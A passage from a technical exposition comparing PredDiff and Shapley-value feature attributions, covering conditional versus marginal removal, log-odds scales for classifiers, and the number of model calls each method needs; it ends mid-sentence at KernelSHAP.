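*The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives an example in which a feature the model ignores gets half of the credit. The model takes features x and y and returns y². Nearly all cases are split about equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a tiny share are (5, 5). At (5, 5), the prediction is 25, while the average prediction is about 2.5. If either feature is 5, the other must be too, so whichever feature is added first gets the full difference of 22.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a conditional Shapley value of 11.25. PredDiff correctly gives x zero, but it also gives y zero, which leaves the whole 22.5 unexplained.

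The same problem arises with continuous features if one estimates the conditional worth by averaging the model's predictions over training cases that match the known values exactly. If no other case shares any of the instance's values, matching a single feature leaves only the instance itself to average over. All n features then get the same Shapley value, 1/n of the difference between the instance's prediction and the average prediction, regardless of the model. The conditional relevances are all zero, because matching all but one feature also leaves only the instance.

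One remedy is to include training cases that are merely close to the instance. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* tries this with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, on a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The attributions change with the tolerance, and the paper finds no clear way to choose it. The model uses only three of its ten features, but the other seven also get nonzero conditional Shapley values. PredDiff would give those seven a relevance of zero at any tolerance, though the relevances of the three used features would still depend on the tolerance.

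### Two experiments with correlated features

Blücher and colleagues repeated their synthetic regression test with four normally distributed features, a to d, with unit variance and pairwise correlations of 0.7. To rule out errors from training, they explained the target function directly instead of a fitted model. The function adds a², 3b, a sine of c, −d³/2 and the interaction 2 sgn(a)|b|. They computed both methods' scores with 800 samples and plotted them against the feature values.

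The PredDiff plots kept the shapes they had with independent features, including the sine and the interaction, but some effects were weaker. The Shapley plots for c and d were tilted, and the correlation obscured the interaction in the Shapley interaction index. Blücher and colleagues conclude that PredDiff is true to both the model and the data.

Both results follow from the formulas. In the relevance of c, every term without c cancels, which leaves the sine minus its expected value given a, b and d. In the conditional Shapley sum, c also gets credit for what it predicts about the other features. When c is added first, c = 1 raises the expected value of 3b by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, although the sine never exceeds 1.

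If the features were independent, the term 3b alone would give a line with a slope of 3. With correlations of 0.7, the other three features predict so much of b that the average slope falls to 1.16. Marginal removal would avoid both the tilt and this loss of strength, because both methods would then give c exactly its sine. The experiment therefore supports conditional PredDiff over conditional Shapley values, but not over the marginal version of either method.

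Fumagalli and colleagues varied the correlation. They drew 10,000 samples of four standard normal features with pairwise correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target was

$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, so x₄ had no effect. They fitted a linear model that included the correct interaction terms and explained its prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1), with 30 repetitions. For the conditional version they used the true conditional distributions, so errors in estimating these distributions can't explain the differences between the methods.

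They report that at a correlation of 0.9 the full effects, which are the PredDiff relevances, were small because the other three features captured the effect of the removed one. The published results are bar charts, but the conditional scores can be calculated exactly for the target function without noise:

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PredDiff: x₁ and x₂, each** | 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
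| **PredDiff: x₃** | 3 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| **PredDiff: x₄ (unused)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley: x₁ and x₂, each** | 2.83 | 2.16 | 1.81 |
| **Shapley: x₃** | 2.33 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| **Shapley: x₄ (unused)** | 0 | 1.18 | 1.68 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature has a Shapley value almost as high as those of the used features. PredDiff still distinguishes it from the others, and the scores of the used features keep the ratio 4:4:3, but they add up to only 0.39 for a prediction of 8. The ratio stays constant only because this instance and the equal correlations together multiply every score by the same factor, (1 − ρ)/(1 + 2ρ).

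The marginal relevances are 4, 4, 3 and 0 at every correlation, because marginal PredDiff draws one feature at a time and so uses only that feature's own distribution. Marginal Shapley values do depend on the correlation, because computing them involves drawing several missing features together. Fumagalli and colleagues write that the correlation changes the marginal Shapley value of x₃, but in the exact calculation that value stays at 7/3, while those of x₁ and x₂ fall from 17/6 to 17/6 − ρ/2.

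### The case for marginal or baseline removal

According to Chen and colleagues, Dominik Janzing and colleagues object to conditional Shapley values because these values can credit features that the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal version, which treats the known features as set by intervention, so that their values carry no information about the others. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* makes the same objection and warns that a conditional Shapley value could make a model look discriminatory even when it correctly ignores a protected characteristic.

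This objection doesn't apply to PredDiff, which gives zero relevance to features the model ignores under any distribution. The reason to prefer marginal PredDiff is that conditional PredDiff can give little relevance to features the model uses. In the example at the start of this section, the model simply returns x₁, yet the conditional relevance of x₁ is only 0.1.

Marginal Shapley values also require choosing whether to draw missing features together or independently, a choice that PredDiff avoids. Suppose two binary features are always equal, each pair of values has a probability of one half, and the model multiplies them. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* notes that the average prediction is 0.5 if the missing features are drawn together, but 0.25 if they are drawn independently. At (1, 1), the Shapley values are therefore 0.25 each with joint draws and 0.375 each with independent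 draws. PredDiff's marginal relevances are 0.5 each in both cases.

The paper recommends a fixed baseline, a reference input that supplies the value of every missing feature. The user can choose the baseline to suit the question. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the same age and differ only in features the applicant can change, so that age receives no attribution. Using a fixed baseline in PredDiff gives occlusion with a chosen replacement value. If the model is linear in the removed feature, a baseline at the feature's mean gives the same relevance as marginal PredDiff, so a single model call can replace the average.

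*The many Shapley values for model explanation* supports its recommendation with a uniqueness result. According to the paper's corollary, Baseline Shapley values are the only scores that are linear in the model, ignore unused features, treat symmetric features equally, don't depend on units of measurement, and never fall when a feature that can only raise the prediction increases. The corollary leaves out completeness, which the theorem behind it includes. This matters for PredDiff because replacing one feature at a time with its baseline value also meets all five listed conditions. Only completeness rules that method out, so the result doesn't favour Shapley values for a user who doesn't need scores that add up.

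### The case for conditional removal

Kjersti Aas and colleagues treat the conditional expectation as the correct worth and develop ways to estimate it when features are dependent. Chen and colleagues cite Christopher Frye and colleagues for the main argument against the marginal version, that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs.

PredDiff replaces only one feature at a time, but this can still produce many unrealistic inputs. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, if x₂ is 1, x₁ has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. About 55% of the marginal replacements are more than two of these standard deviations from that mean, compared with about 5% of the conditional ones.

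Such inputs matter if the model behaves oddly on them. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the model is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

On real data the squared term is always zero, so the model makes the same predictions as f(x) = x₁. At (1, 1), however, marginal PredDiff gives x₁ a relevance of 1 − 20 = −19 and x₂ 1 − 21 = −20. These scores reflect what the model does on inputs that never occur. Blücher and colleagues also warn that explanations that ignore dependencies between features are easy to manipulate, and a developer could do this by adding a term like this one.

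Conditional worths have the opposite limitation. They depend only on predictions for inputs that can occur, so they cannot distinguish models that differ only on other inputs. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 make identical predictions on all real data. For all three models, conditional PredDiff gives both features zero, and conditional Shapley values split the credit equally. Marginal PredDiff and marginal Shapley values do distinguish the models. At (1, 1), both methods give x₁ and x₂ scores of 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 1/2 each for the third.

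### Choosing by purpose

Kumar and colleagues regard the choice between two flawed versions as a basic problem for Shapley explanations. Chen and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the purpose, and recommend the marginal version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the world that produced the data.

Their example of explaining a model is a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults, trained on data from the lending platform LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced as many as ten of them with their means in that order, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values than when it used conditional ones.

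The test favours the marginal version almost by construction. The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its mean lowers them by β_j(x_j − E[X_j]). This is both the feature's marginal Shapley value and its marginal relevance, so marginal PredDiff would have produced the same ranking. Conditional PredDiff would never have led to changing an unused feature, but it could have ranked an influential feature too low because the other features predict it.

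To test the other purpose, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep only some genes from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with conditional values and once with marginal ones. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 genes.

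Conditional PredDiff would be a poor choice for this task. It gives zero to every gene that the lasso dropped, including those among the 40, and small scores to any gene that other genes predict well. When Blücher and colleagues call PredDiff true to the data, they mean that its nonzero scores are guaranteed to come from the model. Chen and colleagues use the phrase for attributions that spread credit to informative features even if the model doesn't use them, and PredDiff never credits such unused features. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal Shapley values did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional Shapley calculation took six hours. For a linear model, marginal PredDiff gives the same scores as marginal Shapley values.

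The two sides also draw different conclusions about fairness from this property. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people without using their body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the analysis, it received conditional Shapley credit because it is correlated with features the model does use, such as waist circumference. They see this as a way to detect models that rely on substitutes for an omitted sensitive feature. PredDiff gives the omitted feature zero, so it misses these substitutes. The pure effect v({j}) − v(∅) can reveal them because it measures how much the expected prediction changes when only the sensitive feature is known.

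More recent work also leaves the choice to the user. In their 2025 guide for practitioners, Fumagalli and colleagues recommend baseline, marginal or conditional removal, depending on whether the explanation should reflect the feature distribution not at all, partially or fully. They ask separately how much of the interactions to include, which is the choice between PredDiff and the Shapley value. In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* endorsed the rule that papers should name the version they compute. This rule would be just as useful for PredDiff, because the relevance of x₁ in the opening example is either 0.1 or 1, depending on the version.

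### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* offers a third option that uses knowledge of which features cause which. Its worth v(S) is the expected prediction after an intervention that sets the features in S to their values. Features outside S change if the intervention affects them, but the causes of the features in S do not change. The marginal version also describes an intervention, but only on the model's inputs, so no other feature responds to it.

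Suppose x₁ is income, x₂ is education, and a model uses only income. If their correlation of 0.9 arises entirely because education raises income, setting education to 1 raises expected income to 0.9. The causal Shapley values are then the same as the conditional ones, 0.55 for income and 0.45 for education. If the correlation instead came entirely from a common cause, such as the parents' wealth, setting education would leave income unchanged. The causal Shapley values would then be 1 and 0, the same as the marginal ones. Causal Shapley values can therefore credit a feature the model ignores only if it affects a feature the model uses.

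*Causal Shapley Values* splits each change in worth into a direct effect, from giving the model the new value, and an indirect effect, from the response of the features that are still unknown. PredDiff has no indirect effects, because no other features are unknown when it adds the last one. With causal worths, PredDiff gives education a relevance of zero whether education causes income or the two only share a common cause. It gives income a relevance of 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second.

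Causal PredDiff also needs less causal knowledge than causal Shapley values. When all the other features are set by intervention, the removed feature depends only on its direct causes. If the data include all the common causes of the features, an imputer can therefore draw replacements from the feature's distribution given its direct causes. For a feature without causes among the inputs, this is the marginal distribution. An exact copy that is an effect of the feature, such as the Fahrenheit column calculated from the Celsius one, then no longer reduces the feature's relevance to zero.

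## Probabilities, logarithms and log-odds in classifiers

A classifier returns a probability for each class, and there is more than one sensible way to measure the distance between two probabilities. When Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced PredDiff, they proposed three measures. Let p be the probability of class c given all the features and p₋ⱼ its probability without feature j:

- the probability difference is p − p₋ⱼ;
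- the information difference is log₂ p − log₂ p₋ⱼ, in bits;
- the weight of evidence is log₂ [p/(1 − p)] − log₂ [p₋ⱼ/(1 − p₋ⱼ)].

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the class, so the weight of evidence is a change in log-odds. Three steps of the same size in probability look very different on the other two scales:

| Change | Probability difference | Information difference | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
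| **0.01 to 0.11** | 0.10 | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| **0.50 to 0.60** | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| **0.89 to 0.99** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.61 |

The first step, from 1% to 11%, makes the class eleven times as probable, while the last, from 89% to 99%, raises its probability by only about a ninth. The two steps are equally large on the log-odds scale because the last one also cuts the combined probability of all other classes from 11% to 1%.

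Zintgraf and colleagues later scored image patches by log-odds, which Covert and colleagues regard as the same analysis with log-odds in place of probability. Blücher and colleagues use base-2 logarithms of probabilities and argue that probabilities and log-odds mishandle interactions. Shapley values involve the same choice, because the worth v(S) can be the expected probability, its logarithm or its log-odds.

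### Two signs of a disease

Suppose half of all patients have a disease. Two signs each appear in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, and the signs occur independently within each group. One patient shows both signs.

With neither sign known, the probability of disease is 0.5. One sign raises it to 0.8. Both raise it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941. The scores for each sign are:

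| Scale | Neither known | One known | Both known | PredDiff | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.141 | 0.221 |
| **Log-probability (bits)** | −1 | −0.322 | −0.087 | 0.234 | 0.456 |
| **Log-odds (base 2)** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

On the probability and log-probability scales, the second sign adds less than the first because the probability cannot exceed 1. PredDiff measures only this second, smaller step. The log-odds scale has no upper limit, and each sign multiplies the odds by four whether or not the other is known.

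The gap widens as evidence accumulates. If a patient shows five such signs, each has a PredDiff relevance of 0.004 bits and a Shapley value of 0.200 bits, while both methods still give each sign 2 in log-odds. A map of probability or log-probability relevances can therefore be blank because there is plenty of independent evidence. Log-odds help in that case, but not when one feature makes another truly superfluous, as in the OR example.

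The agreement in log-odds holds for any number of features that are independent given the class, provided that there are two classes and the worths use exact conditional probabilities. By Bayes' rule, adding feature j to any set S then changes the log-odds by

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x_j \mid c)}{p(x_j \mid \bar c)}$$

where c̄ is the other class. The set S does not appear in this expression, so all the terms of the Shapley sum are equal, and PredDiff is one of them.

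Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, study this PredDiff score for loan applicants. In their example, applicants with the same remaining record default with a probability of 10%, and learning one applicant's use of revolving credit raises this to 20%. This multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the log-odds rise by 0.81 in natural logarithms or 1.17 in base 2. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that such scores can add up to less than the total evidence, as with two copies of one delinquency indicator, or to more, as with two binary features that matter only through their exclusive OR. Moving to log-odds therefore removes the disagreement caused by the ceiling on probabilities, but not the disagreements caused by duplicated features and real interactions.

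### Signs and rankings across scales

A change of scale affects PredDiff less than it affects the Shapley value. Each relevance for a given prediction is the same v(N) minus a different v(N∖{j}). Because the logarithm and the log-odds both increase with the probability, the relevances keep their signs and their order from most positive to most negative on all three scales.

However, a ranking that ignores the signs can change. If the prediction is 0.5, removing A might lower it to 0.3 while removing B raises it to 0.72. B then has the larger probability difference (0.22 against 0.20), but A has the larger score in bits (0.74 against 0.53).

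Even the sign of a Shapley value can depend on whether it is computed from probabilities or log-odds. Suppose learning a feature first lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.35, and learning it second raises it from 0.8 to 0.92. In probabilities, the Shapley value is the average of −0.15 and 0.12, which is −0.015. In base-2 log-odds, the steps are −0.89 and 1.52, so the Shapley value is +0.32. The second step counts for more in log-odds because its probabilities are closer to 1.

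*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that the order of important features changes when it converts scores from TreeSHAP, a fast Shapley algorithm for models built from decision trees, from log-odds to probabilities. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) helps explain why, using models that turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. A feature's Shapley value for the sum is linear in that feature's value and doesn't depend on the other features, but its Shapley value for the probability depends on the values and variances of all the features. The paper also warns that when the output is the final yes-or-no decision, Shapley values can differ greatly between similar cases on either side of the cut-off.

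### The information reading

An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. With the worth v(S) = log₂ p(c | x_S), the PredDiff relevance is

$$PD_j = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c \mid x_{N \setminus \{j\}})}$$

This is the information that x_j adds about class c when all the other features are already known. If c is the true class, PD_j is the number of bits by which x_j reduces the surprise. The Shapley value is the weighted average of

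$$\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_S, x_j)}{p(c \mid x_S)}$$

over all the smaller conditioning sets S as well as the largest one. For the patient with two signs, the disease starts with 1 bit of surprise and ends with 0.087. The sign that arrives first removes 0.678 bits and the second removes 0.234. PredDiff gives both signs the second figure, and the Shapley value gives both the average, 0.456.

The scores depend on the class. For "no disease", the same sign has a PredDiff relevance of −1.766 bits and a Shapley value of −1.544 bits. The PredDiff score now has the larger magnitude because the probability of "no disease" falls by a larger factor at the second step. With two classes, subtracting a sign's score for one class from its score for the other gives its log-odds score. This is 0.234 − (−1.766) = 2 for PredDiff and 0.456 − (−1.544) = 2 for the Shapley value.

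### Calibration and zero probabilities

The information interpretation assumes that the classifier's outputs are true conditional probabilities and that the imputer follows the conditional distribution. Under these assumptions, averaging the outputs over the missing features gives exactly p(c | x_S). If the outputs are wrong, the averages are wrong too, and the two methods can disagree even in log-odds.

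An overconfident classifier that doubles all the log-odds in the disease example gives a probability of 0.996 to a patient with both signs and still gives 0.5 to a patient with only one. Among patients who show the first sign, 68% also show the second, so the average output with only one sign known is 0.68 × 0.996 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.837. With neither, one and both signs known, the log-odds are now 0, 2.36 and 8 instead of 0, 2 and 4. PredDiff therefore gives each sign 5.64 and the Shapley value gives each 4, although the signs themselves have not changed.

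Blücher and colleagues correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which multiplies the network's class scores by a single constant before the softmax. Here, multiplying by one half restores the correct outputs, and both methods again give 2.

Good calibration alone doesn't guarantee that a feature's relevance measures how much information it carries about the class. A classifier that uses only the first sign and returns 0.8 or 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the patients it scores at 0.8 have the disease. PredDiff gives the second sign a relevance of zero. This correctly describes the classifier, but the second sign still carries information about the disease.

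Logarithms also fail when a probability is zero. Blücher and colleagues apply the Laplace correction. For a classifier with K classes that was trained on M instances, it replaces each probability p by

$$\frac{pM + 1}{M + K}$$

With two classes and 1,000 training instances, a probability of zero becomes 1/1,002. A feature that moves the output from 0 to 1 then scores 9.97 bits. With 100,000 instances, it would score 16.6 bits. The correction hardly affects moderate probabilities, but the most extreme scores depend on the size of the training set, so they are not comparable between models trained on different amounts of data.

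### The argument for logarithms

Blücher and colleagues base their preference for logarithms on interactions. For regression, they require the joint effect of two features to be zero if the model adds separate functions of them. For classification, their equation 10 says that features a and b do not interact if they are independent given the class and the remaining features:

$$p(x_a, x_b \mid c, x_{\text{rest}}) = p(x_a \mid c, x_{\text{rest}})\; p(x_b \mid c, x_{\text{rest}})$$

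The two signs of the disease satisfy this condition. In such a case, Blücher and colleagues expect the score of a not to depend on p(c | x_b), the prediction from b alone. With raw probabilities and two features, the Shapley value is

$$\varphi_a = \tfrac12 \bigl[p(c \mid x_a) - p(c) + p(c \mid x_a, x_b) - p(c \mid x_b)\bigr]$$

and nothing cancels. With their logarithmic worth, equation 15, Bayes' rule lets them write the joint prediction as

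$$p(c \mid x_a, x_b) = \frac{p(c \mid x_a)\, p(c \mid x_b)}{p(c)} \cdot \frac{p(x_a)\, p(x_b)}{p(x_a, x_b)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term for p(c | x_b) then drops out, which gives their equation 16:

$$\varphi_a = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_a)}{p(c)} + \frac12 \log_2 \frac{p(x_a)\, p(x_b)}{p(x_a, x_b)}$$

The same substitution gives the PredDiff relevance:

$$PD_a = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_a)}{p(c)} + \log_2 \frac{p(x_a)\, p(x_b)}{p(x_a, x_b)}$$

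The second term measures how strongly the features depend on each other when the class is unknown. Because this term is the dividend of the pair, PredDiff includes all of it and the Shapley value includes half. In the disease example, each sign occurs in half of all patients, and both occur together in 34%. The term is therefore log₂(0.25/0.34) = −0.444, so the PredDiff score is 0.678 − 0.444 = 0.234 and the Shapley value is 0.678 − 0.222 = 0.456.

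Because of the remaining term, the score of a still depends on the value of b. If the patient shows the first sign but not the second, the PredDiff relevance of the first rises from 0.234 to 1.322 bits, and its Shapley value rises from 0.456 to 1. In log-odds, the first sign's attribution is 2 in both cases under both methods. Blücher and colleagues call the dependence term inevitable because the predictions for different classes depend on each other. But the term is the same for every class, so it cancels when two classes are compared.

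*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) uses this cancellation for naive Bayes, a classifier that assumes features are independent given the class. Its log-probability for each class contains the term −log p(x), which depends on all the features jointly. Taking log-odds removes that term and leaves one contribution per feature.

### The factorising imputer

Why, then, do Blücher and colleagues reject log-odds? Their argument concerns the joint effect, which is the relevance of the pair minus the two main effects. As in regression, each main effect draws replacements for one feature without regard to the value of its partner. For features that satisfy equation 10, they obtain two terms in equation 11. With no remaining features, they are

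$$\log_2 \frac{p(x_a, x_b)}{p(x_a)\, p(x_b)} + \log_2 \int p(z_a, z_b \mid c)\, \frac{p(z_a)}{p(z_a \mid x_b)}\, \frac{p(z_b)}{p(z_b \mid x_a)}\, dz_a\, dz_b$$

The first term is the local mutual information, which is the earlier dependence term with its sign reversed. The second arises because each main effect does not account for the other feature. For the two signs, the terms are 0.444 and −0.302 bits, which sum to a joint effect of 0.142 bits.

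To remove both terms, Blücher and colleagues propose a factorising imputer, which makes the replacements for the two features independent of each other. They draw two pairs of replacements and swap the second members. They state that both terms then vanish for logarithms, while raw probabilities and log-odds would still violate the no-interaction property.

The disease example contradicts this. The factorising imputer replaces each sign with a fair coin toss. Replacing one sign gives an average probability of (0.941 + 0.5)/2 = 0.721, and replacing both gives 0.5. The pair's relevance is log₂(0.941/0.5) = 0.913, and each main effect is log₂(0.941/0.721) = 0.385. Subtracting both main effects from the pair's relevance still leaves a joint effect of 0.142 bits.

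The derivation mistakenly treats the imputer's distribution as the distribution of the data. Bayes' rule puts p(x_a, x_b) into the classifier's output, and a different imputer changes only how one averages that output. The two terms do vanish if the features are also independent in the data.

That condition leads to what Blücher and colleagues call the local mutual information dilemma. The features would have to be independent both given the class and overall, and the simplest way to achieve this is for one of them to carry no information about the class. Otherwise, they write, one must either calculate the local mutual information, which is difficult in practice, or break the dependence and evaluate the model off-manifold. With two classes there is no other way to satisfy both conditions. If the first class has prior probability π, features that are independent given the class satisfy

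$$p(x_a, x_b) - p(x_a)\,p(x_b) = \pi(1 - \pi)\,\bigl[p(x_a \mid c) - p(x_a \mid \bar c)\bigr]\,\bigl[p(x_b \mid c) - p(x_b \mid \bar c)\bigr]$$

This is zero for all values only if one of the features is uninformative. For the two signs it is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the difference between 0.34 and 0.25.

### Which conditioning decides the result

The joint effect looks different if each replacement takes the partner's value into account, so that the single-feature scores are ordinary conditional relevances. Blücher and colleagues call this complete conditioning and work it out only for logarithms. The joint effects of the two signs are:

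| Scale | Replacements ignore the partner | Complete conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0 | 0.159 |
| **Log-probability** | 0.142 | 0.444 |
| **Log-odds** | −1.266 | 0 |

Rejecting log-odds is therefore correct for the first column, but the logarithms fail there too. The zero for raw probabilities comes from the symmetry of the example and disappears if the disease is rarer. Under complete conditioning, which matches the conditional worths in the Shapley formula, only log-odds give the two signs a joint effect of zero.

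Log-odds can also pass in the first column if one changes the order of two steps. So far, each worth has been the log-odds of an average probability. The alternative is to calculate the log-odds for each replacement and average those. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that the two orders generally give different worths. If the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability, in natural logarithms, their average is 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are 1.05. For the two signs, the order of the steps and the choice of distribution give four versions:

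| Replacements | What one averages | PredDiff | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional** | Probabilities | 2 | 2 |
| **Conditional** | Log-odds | 1.28 | 2 |
| **Marginal** | Probabilities | 2.63 | 2 |
| **Marginal** | Log-odds | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value is 2 in every row because the signs are interchangeable and their values must add up to 4. PredDiff matches it in the first row because the exact conditional probabilities make each sign's evidence additive. It matches in the last row because the log-odds are a sum of one function per sign, and marginal averaging preserves such sums. PredDiff differs from the Shapley value in the other two rows because each combines an average with a distribution that doesn't suit it.

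The two versions in which the methods agree can give different scores from each other. If only 10% of patients have the disease, a sign still multiplies the odds by four, so the first version gives it a score of 2. Only 26% of patients now show the sign, so its average contribution to the log-odds is 0.26 × 2 − 0.74 × 2 = −0.96. The marginal version subtracts this average and gives the sign a score of 2 − (−0.96) = 2.96. Lemaire and Clérot's Shapley values for naive Bayes follow the marginal version, and they differ from the plain log-odds contributions by a constant for each feature.

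### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the log-odds compare class c with all the others combined. Features that are independent within each class usually aren't independent within that mixture, so the log-odds are no longer a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

Suppose an infection is either bacterial or viral and is in either the lungs or the throat, with all four combinations equally likely. One sign appears in 80% of bacterial and 20% of viral infections, and another appears in 80% of lung and 20% of throat infections. The signs are independent within each of the four classes. For a patient with both signs, the probability of a bacterial lung infection is 0.25 when neither sign is known, 0.4 when one is known and 0.64 when both are known.

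Each sign multiplies the probability by 1.6, so both methods give it 0.678 bits when applied to the logarithm of the probability. The log-odds rise by 1 with the first sign and by 1.415 with the second, so PredDiff gives each sign 1.415 and the Shapley value gives each 1.208. This reverses the result for two classes. The methods agree on the logarithms because the signs are independent over all patients, even though both are informative. They differ on the log-odds because the signs are dependent among patients with one of the other three infections. Each sign appears in 40% of those patients, so independence would imply that both appear together in 16%, but they do so in only 12%.

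Lemaire and Clérot acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they also assume that the features are independent given the other classes combined. Under that assumption, each sign in the example contributes 1, and the probability of a bacterial lung infection would be 57% instead of 64%.

Comparing two classes at a time avoids the extra assumption. If the features are independent within each class, learning x_j changes log₂ [p(c | x_S)/p(c′ | x_S)] by log₂ [p(x_j | c)/p(x_j | c′)] for any two classes c and c′ and every S, so PredDiff and the Shapley value agree for every pair. In the comparison with a viral lung infection, the first sign scores 2, and the second scores 0 because both infections are in the lungs. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) builds a Shapley method on such ratios. It gives each feature a vector with one component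 per class and proves that only this vector satisfies a version of Shapley's axioms for class probabilities.

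## Cost, estimation and experimental comparison

Running the model is usually the most compute-intensive part of explaining a prediction, so researchers compare attribution methods by the number of model calls they need. Computing the full Shapley sum takes far more calls than PredDiff, but estimating the sum by sampling or regression removes much of the difference.

### Counting model calls

Estimating the PredDiff relevances of all n features takes three steps:

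1. Run the model on the instance to get v(N).
2. For each feature j, draw l replacement values from the imputer and run the model on each, keeping all the other features fixed.
3. Average the l predictions to estimate v(N∖{j}), and subtract this average from v(N).

This requires nl + 1 calls. The full Shapley sum takes more work:

1. Run the model on the instance to get v(N), and use the average prediction on the training data as v(∅).
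2. For every other set S, draw l replacements for the features outside S, run the model on each and average the predictions.
3. Insert the worths into the Shapley formula for each feature.

The full Shapley sum requires (2ⁿ − 2)l + 1 model calls. These cover all n features, because the features' Shapley values use the same worths. With n = 20 features and l = 100 draws per set, PredDiff needs 2,001 calls and the full Shapley sum needs about 105 million. At 1,000 calls per second, PredDiff takes two seconds and the full sum takes 29 hours. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that a fixed baseline needs only one call per set, which reduces the counts to 21 and about a million.

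Blücher and colleagues overstate the cost of Shapley values in their table of scaling behaviour, which gives it as N!, the number of orders in which N features can arrive. Many orders pass through the same sets, and the worth of a set doesn't depend on the order in which its members arrived, so the number of worths is only 2ᴺ. Elsewhere in the paper, they use 2ᴺ themselves when they count PredDiff's interaction terms. The difference is large:

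| | 10 features | 20 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worths for PredDiff** | 11 | 21 | 51 |
| **Worths for Shapley values** | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| **Orders** | 3,628,800 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ |

If the predictions with replaced values have a standard deviation of s, l draws give the relevance a standard error of s/√l. Replacing the size of the large central flat gives a price of 170 or 70, so s is 50, and 100 draws give a standard error of 5. Blücher and colleagues estimate such errors by bootstrapping, which resamples the existing predictions and needs no further model calls. In their synthetic regression test, a few draws showed the general trend of a relevance, but resolving the two branches produced by an interaction took more.

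For classifiers, using too few draws also biases the estimates, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. For the patient with two signs of a disease, each sign has a relevance of 0.234 bits, but estimates from a single draw average 0.292 bits, a bias of 0.058 bits. With ten draws, the bias falls to about 0.005 bits.

### Sampling orders

A Shapley value is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders can estimate it. With marginal replacements, the procedure is:

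1. Draw a random order of the features and a random case from the training data.
2. Replace the values of this case with those of the instance, one feature at a time in the chosen order, and run the model after each replacement.
3. Credit each change in the prediction to the feature just replaced.
4. Repeat with new orders and new cases, and average the credits for each feature.

Each order takes n calls, because all orders end at the instance and can share its prediction. One round of PredDiff, with one draw per feature, also takes n calls. The number of calls sampling needs therefore depends on how much the credits vary from one order to the next, not on the exponential number of sets.

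For an additive model, Shapley draws vary exactly as much as PredDiff draws. Replacing feature j changes the prediction by the same amount whatever values the other features have, so both methods average the same differences and reach the same precision with the same number of model calls. Even when features interact, PredDiff isn't always more precise. In the price model, a single draw for size has a standard deviation of 50 under PredDiff and 47 under the Shapley value.

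Interactions among many features can greatly increase the number of samples needed to estimate Shapley values. Take the earlier example in which the worth rises from 0 to 1 only when all 100 features are known, and suppose that missing features have fixed replacements. PredDiff computes each feature's relevance, which is 1, exactly with one call. In a sampled order, only the last feature gets any credit, so each feature gets 1 in about one order in 100 and 0 otherwise. Estimating its Shapley value of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 takes 9,900 orders.

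Conditional replacements also make Shapley values harder to estimate. They depend on which features are known, so the procedure has to make new draws for each set instead of using one training case throughout an order. Every difference then includes noise from all the missing features. Suppose an additive model has n independent features whose replacements are equally noisy. When m features are missing before j is added, the two worths together contain noise from 2m − 1 replacements. Averaging over m from 1 to n gives n, so the Shapley estimate has n times the variance of PredDiff's. With 50 features, the Shapley estimate needs 50 times as many model calls as PredDiff for the same precision.

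Sharing draws also helps PredDiff. For regression, Blücher and colleagues compute all the averages in a joint effect from the same replacements, which removes much of the noise from the difference between those averages.

### Estimating Shapley values by regression

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, estimates all Shapley values at once. It looks for a constant φ₀ and one score per feature whose sums come as close as possible to the worths:

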